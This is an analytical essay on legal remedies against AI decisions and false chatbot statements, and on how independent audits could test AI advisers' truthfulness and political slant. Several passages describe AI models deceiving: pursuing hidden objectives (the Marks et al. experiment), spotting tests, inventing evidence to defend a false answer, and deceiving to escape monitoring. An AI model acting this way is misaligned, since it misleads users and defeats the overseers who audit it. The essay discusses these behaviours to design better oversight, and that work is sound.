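European law gives people rights against automated decisions outside the courtroom. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, she can still insist on human review, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

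In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person click "approve" each time. A bank had refused a German woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but wouldn't disclose the factors it used or their weights. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whom to lend to. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

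Under that reasoning, a company that supplies verdicts can't always escape responsibility by calling them advice. If officials nearly always strike people off the roll when the software finds that they have moved, the software's finding may count as the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court said what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her a credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company could not just give her a complicated formula, though it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or court, which would decide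 how much she could see.

An explanation of that kind is possible even when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. The woman at the polling station doesn't need to know how the software weighs a thousand signals. An official can tell her that she would still be on the roll if not for a gas account at another address, and she can then prove that the account isn't hers. The system's operator should establish the account's effect by rerunning the system without it, because the AI's own explanation of its finding may be plausible but wrong.

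Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation makes a decision using a system the Act lists as high-risk, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person concerned thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list includes systems that help judges to research and interpret facts, so the right could cover an AI adviser in court. It doesn't clearly include software for maintaining electoral rolls, though the GDPR might still protect the woman there.

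Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amending law postponed the duties for the listed systems until 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 depends on those rules, so people will probably get little use from the right before then.

Neither law covers a chatbot's general verdict on a public claim. If a citizen reads in a chatbot's answer that the identification law cut turnout by two points, the chatbot has made no decision about her, and the claim concerns no identifiable person. The verdict may influence how a million people vote, but these provisions give none of them a right to an explanation.

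Someone who posts about the law on social media is in a stronger position. If a platform removes or demotes her post in the EU for breaking its rules on misinformation, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell her why and whether it used automated means. She can complain to the platform, which can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. She can then take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. A reader who reported the post can use the same two procedures if the platform leaves it up. In both cases the issue is whether the post broke the law or the platform's rules, so a false claim that broke neither can stay up.

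### False statements about named people

People have had more success challenging AI statements about themselves, though not consistently. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and he soon established that the story was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

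The regional court in Hamburg took a stricter line that September. It issued a preliminary order forbidding xAI to repeat Grok's claim on X that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Besides the difference in the two countries' laws, ChatGPT had answered one sceptical journalist in private, whereas anyone could read Grok's post. A private answer can also do damage if enough people get it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI search results that it says falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

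OpenAI's defence against Walters's defamation claim in Georgia depends on users knowing that chatbots make things up, so it should get weaker as chatbots improve. A company that sold a superintelligent adviser to courts and parliaments as the world's most reliable source could not then argue that no reasonable person believes it. But the few people the adviser falsely accused would be worse off than Walters, because almost everyone would believe the accusation.

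The EU's GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities examined ChatGPT and concluded that warning users about its unreliability was not enough to meet the accuracy requirement, but the authorities have found it harder to say what would be enough.

Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb show how hard it can be to correct what an AI says about a person. One concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date. The other concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children. The story was false but included his real home town and the correct number of children. By the time noyb complained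 in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer repeated the story, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model itself still contained it.

A language model has no single entry for Holmen that an engineer can correct the way an editor corrects an article in a newspaper's archive, because what the model has learned about him is spread across its weights. The company can retrain it, have it look up a reliable source, or filter its answers. Filters are quick but crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not complete an answer containing the name Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. It had earlier said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when in fact he was the whistleblower who exposed it. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone about his role in exposing the bribery.

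### Claims about nobody in particular

Defamation and data protection law can't help with the turnout verdict, because it names no one. If the verdict is wrong, everyone is harmed a little, and no individual has enough at stake to sue even if the law allowed it. Unless the claim is used as evidence in a court case, a citizen usually has no official to take her objection to.

Newspapers offer a model. A reader in Britain can complain to the Independent Press Standards Organisation about a significant factual error in one of its member papers, even if the story has nothing to do with her. If the paper won't correct the error, the organisation can require a correction and decide how prominent it must be. Membership is voluntary, and critics think the organisation is too gentle with the papers that fund it. But the system has the features needed to contest a finding. The article is public, the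 complainant can submit evidence against it, and someone other than the editor can find it wrong.

A similar body for AI advisers would first need a fixed text to judge, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, words its answer afresh for each reader and may change its verdict when the question is phrased differently. The complainant could submit her conversation, and the body could ask the same version about the claim many times to see how often it gives the disputed answer. The body would also have to limit complaints, since campaigners could use AI to write thousands of them. It might take up a claim only if many people had asked about it or if a complainant produced evidence that the adviser had overlooked.

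Correcting a chatbot's error would be harder than correcting a newspaper's. The company could change the answer for future users, but those who had already received the wrong one would never know. Most chatbots keep a history of each user's conversations, so a company could search these for the wrong answer and send a correction to everyone who received it. Users might dislike being reminded that the company can search what they ask, but some would still prefer that to voting based on a figure the company knew was wrong.

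## What would an audit of machine verdicts have to show?

Complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices. If an adviser tells a million people that the identification law had no effect on turnout, and none of them has seen contrary evidence, nobody will complain. An audit, meaning an independent examination of how a system performs across many verdicts, can find such errors because the auditors decide what to check.

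### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. A false statement isn't necessarily negligent. If a county publishes the wrong vote total and corrects it a month later, an AI adviser that repeats the wrong total before the correction isn't negligent, but one that still repeats it a year later probably is.

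This standard does not depend on what the system believes or why it made the statement. Evans and colleagues chose it partly because nobody has a reliable way to read an AI system's beliefs. They also saw that a developer could satisfy a rule requiring only honesty by training the system to believe a convenient falsehood.

Under their proposal, evaluators would use all the evidence now available to decide how likely a statement is to be false. They would then check whether an AI could have known this, either by putting the same question to similar systems or by having a set of benchmark systems score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The first method fails if the similar systems all have the same incentive to mislead, because each will make the others look careful, so the evaluators might then have to build a system of their own.

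The standard also depends on how confidently the adviser speaks. "The law cut turnout by two points" might count as negligent, while "The closest comparison states suggest a loss of about two points, but others suggest none" would not. An adviser could exploit this by hedging everything. Evans and colleagues expect constant caveats to irritate users, who would prefer systems that avoid them, and an audit could also reward justified confidence directly.

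An average accuracy score could let many small inaccuracies outweigh one serious falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each statement's falsity as

(1 − accuracy)^*a*

where a larger *a* gives more weight to serious falsehoods. If *a* is 1, ten statements with an accuracy of 0.6 add up to 4, four times as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, they add up to only 0.64.

Evans and colleagues proposed certification bodies to test systems before release and adjudication bodies to rule on complaints afterwards. Certifiers can stop a bad system before it misleads anyone, but their test questions may not resemble what people ask. Adjudicators review real conversations, but only after the system has answered.

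Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture such bodies. A government that controlled the adjudicators could have them declare a true statement negligent, and developers would then train their systems not to make it. To reduce this danger, Evans and colleagues would have adjudicators concentrate on the most obvious untruths, treat many rulings as provisional and let systems express unorthodox views with suitable caveats. China's pre-release content tests show how a government can use certification to impose its politics.

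Neither the US Congress nor the European Union has created a body to certify or adjudicate the truth of AI answers. Researchers have built many tests of truthfulness since 2021, and lawmakers have begun to require audits of AI companies, though mostly for dangers other than false answers. Appointing auditors who could only publish their results would be a more modest step than appointing adjudicators who could punish statements. A government would also gain less by controlling the auditors, though it could still use a biased audit to discredit an adviser.

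### Claims the developer has not seen

Auditors could begin by writing a few thousand claims, researching the answers and keeping both secret. The claims should resemble what people ask and include true ones. To test causal claims, the auditors could plant an effect in turnout records.

Before the test, the auditors would publish a cryptographic hash of their file of claims and answers, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code doesn't reveal the claims, but changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code. When the auditors publish the file after the test, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that no answer was altered to help or hurt the adviser.

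Sealed claims can expose a developer that has trained its system on published tests. If an adviser gets 96 per cent of old, published claims right but only 88 per cent of equally difficult sealed ones, it has probably learned some of the published answers. Auditors can use each sealed claim only once, because the developer may see the questions as they pass through its servers. The auditors should send the claims from ordinary accounts, mixed with everyday requests, so that the adviser is less likely to recognise a test.

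Secrecy doesn't make the auditors' own answers correct, so the audit also needs claims that somebody other than the auditors will settle.

### Claims that later events settle

Auditors can test an adviser on forecasts, and also on some claims about the present that later evidence can settle. An adviser could judge whether a preliminary election result is right before officials recount the ballots by hand, or whether an early unemployment figure is right before statisticians revise it. The auditors would record each verdict and the adviser's stated confidence, then compare them with the later evidence. This comparison can reveal mistakes that the adviser shares with human experts.

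The wait also lets auditors test calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Three imaginary advisers each give 100 verdicts and get 90 right.

| | Confidence in its verdicts | Verdicts that were right | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 90% on all 100 | 90 | 0.090 |
| Adviser B | 99% on all 100 | 90 | 0.098 |
| Adviser C | 95% on 80, and 70% on the other 20 | 76 and 14 | 0.080 |

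C is the most useful because it shows users which 20 verdicts to doubt. B does worst because it is overconfident, and its penalty compared with A is the square of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy:

(0.99 − 0.90)² = 0.0081.

Squaring makes small gaps between confidence and accuracy almost disappear, which is a problem when testing very accurate advisers. Suppose an adviser claims 99.9 per cent confidence in every verdict but is right only 99 per cent of the time. Its users see ten times as many errors as it led them to expect, yet the overconfidence adds less than 0.0001 to its score. Auditors should therefore also publish how many verdicts were wrong at each level of confidence.

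### Pairs that differ only in political side

Auditors can test for political slant with pairs of prompts that keep the same figures but swap the parties. A single mismatch between verdicts might be an accident, so auditors need many pairs. Suppose an adviser gives matching verdicts on 370 of 400 pairs. If it has no slant, the 30 mismatches should favour each party about equally often. If 22 favour one party and 8 the other, the adviser is probably slanted, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

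Pairs built on invented laws and places can still miss a slant that concerns one real person, such as the adviser's owner.

### Errors and changes between audits

The developer should publish a list of its adviser's known errors, with the date each one began, roughly how many people received it, and when and how the company corrected it. The dates would show how long the company takes to fix its mistakes. If most of the errors helped one party, auditors would have reason to look for a cause.

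The list can also help to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. Suppose users' complaints expose 60 errors about elections in a year, and auditors working separately find 40, of which 12 are also on the users' list. The auditors found a fifth of the errors that users found. If they found a fifth of all errors, the total is

40 ÷ 0.2 = 200.

Together the users and auditors found 88 different errors (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves about 112 that nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true number of undiscovered errors is probably higher, because conspicuous errors are more likely to appear on both lists.

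An annual audit also goes out of date whenever the company changes the adviser. The company should keep a log of changes to the model, its instructions, its filters and the sources it searches, and of who approved each change. After every change, an auditor's program could put the same few hundred claims to the adviser and report which verdicts had changed. This might have caught Grok's February 2025 instruction on the day somebody added it, if the claims had included some about Musk and misinformation.

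The program should run on other days too, in case the company leaves a change out of the log. It should ask each question several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary even when nobody has altered it.

### How many verdicts would auditors need to check?

If an adviser is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* verdicts contains no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a sample of 300, this is

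0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

Auditors who find no errors in 300 random verdicts can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level, they need about 3,000 verdicts without an error. If they find one error among the 3,000, they can say only that the rate is below about 0.16 per cent. At an hour per claim, checking 3,000 would take one person nearly two working years. Evans and colleagues concluded that auditors would have to automate at least part of the work.

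A low average error rate can still hide a few errors that matter a great deal. Suppose an adviser gives a million verdicts during an election campaign and slants ten that could decide the result. If the rest are correct, it is 99.999 per cent accurate. A random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including any particular verdict, so it misses all ten with probability

0.997^10 ≈ 97%.

To have a 95 per cent chance of including even one of them, the auditors would have to check about 259,000 verdicts. If they found only one, they would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

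### Looking where a slant would matter

Auditors can do better by focusing on claims that somebody might want to slant. Before the campaign, they could list topics such as close races, accusations against candidates and bills that would affect the adviser's owner. Suppose 2,000 of the million verdicts are on these topics, including all ten slanted ones. If the auditors check a random half of the 2,000, they have about one chance in 1,000 of missing all ten. If the list covers only five of the ten, the chance of missing all five is about 3 per cent.

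The auditors should report these results separately, because errors on contentious topics are a poor measure of the adviser's overall accuracy. They should also keep the list secret and still check some verdicts at random, since a developer that could predict the list would know where to be careful.

Evans and colleagues also suggest searching for an adviser's worst falsehoods. They doubt that any system can avoid serious mistakes on every question, but think that one might reliably avoid lying to cover up a mistake. An auditor could test this by asking follow-up questions after a wrong answer. If the adviser wrongly says that turnout fell by two points, the auditor could ask for the totals for both elections, then show it the official table. A good adviser would withdraw the figure, and inventing a second table to defend it would be a more serious fault than the original error.

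Training records can expose a slant that appears in very few answers. They might include instructions for human raters to mark down criticism of the company, or a batch of examples that all favour one party. Auditors could also compare the model's verdicts before and after a particular stage of training to see which ones changed.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that suggests this access can help. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and the teams knew there was probably something to find.

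### What present laws require auditors to check

Lawmakers have begun to require or encourage outside examination of AI companies and online platforms.

| | Is it compulsory? | What do outsiders examine? | Who hires them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for the largest developers | Compliance with duties on catastrophic risk | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks that an AI system poses | Usually the company, if it wants an assessment |
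| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Usually the company |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | Compliance and systemic risk | The Commission |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines | Compliance, including duties on systemic risk | The platform or search engine |

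None of these laws sets a general standard for the truth of AI answers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require regular audits of the main AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin a year later.

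The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A false verdict that changed an election result would not meet this definition.

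The act forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this applies to what the companies say about their models, not to what the models tell users. Developers must sometimes report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but they have no similar duty when a model deceives the public.

Much of the act would still be useful in an audit of verdicts. Auditors get access to all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, and they must describe their methods, any conflicts of interest and any material breaches. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it may redact trade secrets and some other information. Cooley (2026) sees the act as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

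California's two laws are more flexible. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. It doesn't define the risks they may assess, so a company could ask one to assess the risk that its adviser misleads voters. But no company has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as a voluntary framework for safety.

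AB 1405 regulates auditors. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit would cover whether verdicts are true only if another law required them to be true.

Europe comes somewhat closer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the broadly capable models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a voluntary code that helps companies comply, the risks they should assess include "harmful manipulation", which covers using deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. That category could include an adviser that systematically misled voters, but probably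 not one that made ordinary mistakes about turnout.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and auditors check whether they comply. Grok's public replies appear on X, one of these platforms, so an auditor could ask whether the company had considered what happens when Grok answers election questions wrongly. The auditor would judge how X managed that risk, but would not have to measure how often Grok was right.

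The July 2025 order against slanted AI is the American rule most concerned with whether AI answers are true, but it covers only the AI that federal agencies buy, as Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains. Its implementing memorandum, M-26-04, does not require an independent audit.

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see training records and recent changes that an annual visitor might miss. But the companies made both commitments in response to worries about safety and control, and the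 terms reported in the press did not include checking whether models tell the public the truth.

A legislature could fill part of this gap without creating an official list of truths. It could require developers to publish how accurate their AI advisers are on particular kinds of claim, and have auditors check the figures. American consumer law already covers some claims about accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 per cent on general-purpose content. Audits would extend such checks to companies that nobody has complained about.

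### Who should choose and pay the auditors?

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result of an assessment, but they allow the assessed company to pay the auditor. A developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to write favorable reports.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported levels just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).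 These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how the auditors were chosen and paid.

AI developers could likewise pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms. Every developer would pay whether or not it liked the results, and none could dismiss its auditor. This body would need protection from the government as well as the companies. A cross-party committee could appoint its head for a fixed term, and a published method for the draw would let opposition parties check that officials hadn't chosen a friendly firm.

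The prospect of a job at the audited company can also compromise auditors. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for an audited company for a year after the audit. The law as passed forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit ends. Embedded evaluators might be especially tempted, because they would spend months alongside possible future colleagues. Regular rotation and a longer ban would both help, though either could make it harder to recruit people with scarce skills.

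DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers, although the developers would still hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar arrangement. Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

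### Who audits the auditors?

After Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron, the United States created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A similar board for AI could repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks, as the inspectors in Gujarat did.

The board could also test auditors by planting several faults in a model and checking how many they find. The faults might include a slant against one party, or a false figure that appears only when somebody asks about a particular county. An auditor that found only two faults out of ten should not certify an adviser for a parliament. The board would need new faults each time, because auditors, like models, can learn to pass a test.

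AB 1405 creates some oversight of this kind. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report them. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence, and California's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

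Boards could inspect other boards indefinitely, so at some point the public has to be able to check some of the work directly. If the auditors publish their sealed claims and the adviser's answers after each test, a newspaper or an opposition party can recheck any of them. Supporters and opponents of the identification law could each choose 50 claims to examine. They would need enough time and skill to follow the evidence on those claims, but they wouldn't have to trust the auditors' integrity.

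Secret reviews rule this out. In September 2026 a group of advocates wrote to President Trump, asking the White House to publish the federal government's new voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models and to develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable when a test involves weapons or security flaws. Auditors checking claims about turnout have much less reason for it, except to keep the questions sealed until the test is over.

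### Using AI to audit AI

People can't check a million verdicts, so AI systems would have to do most of the checking. Evans and colleagues suggest several levels of investigation. Cheap software would check many statements, and people would investigate the few where its answer was uncertain or somebody would pay for a closer look. The most thorough investigations would be rare enough to involve panels of experts and detailed public reports, and developers would train the software to predict the results of these investigations.

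If 1,000 of a million verdicts are false, an AI auditor that flags 90 per cent of false verdicts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of true ones would flag 900 false verdicts and 9,990 true ones. People would then have 10,890 verdicts to examine instead of a million, and about one in twelve of the flagged verdicts would be false. The auditor would miss the other 100 false verdicts, and people would have little chance of finding them in a random sample of the 989,110 it didn't flag.

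Those 100 could include all ten slanted verdicts if the AI auditor has learned the same slant as the adviser, which can happen even if different developers built them. The auditors could plant known falsehoods among the verdicts, some slanted towards each party, and count how many the AI auditor catches. They should do this separately for each kind of claim, since an AI that is good at spotting wrong dates may still miss bad comparisons between states.

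A superintelligent adviser would be harder to audit. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand every important subject at least as well as the systems they evaluate, but recognise that people will eventually fall short of this. Auditors would then have to rely on AI systems they already trusted, or check that the developer had used a training method known to produce truthful systems. Evans and colleagues find it very unclear whether a system trained to be truthful on questions people can check would also be truthful on those they can't. They would be extremely concerned if nobody could tell whether such a system was truthful or deceptive.

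Auditors could test a superintelligent adviser on later events, planted effects and machine-checkable proofs, but these tests would not cover many one-off historical and causal questions. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to describe any matters within an audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. An audit of a superintelligent adviser might need a long section on these omissions and gaps, and a parliament would have to read it before deciding which verdicts to use.
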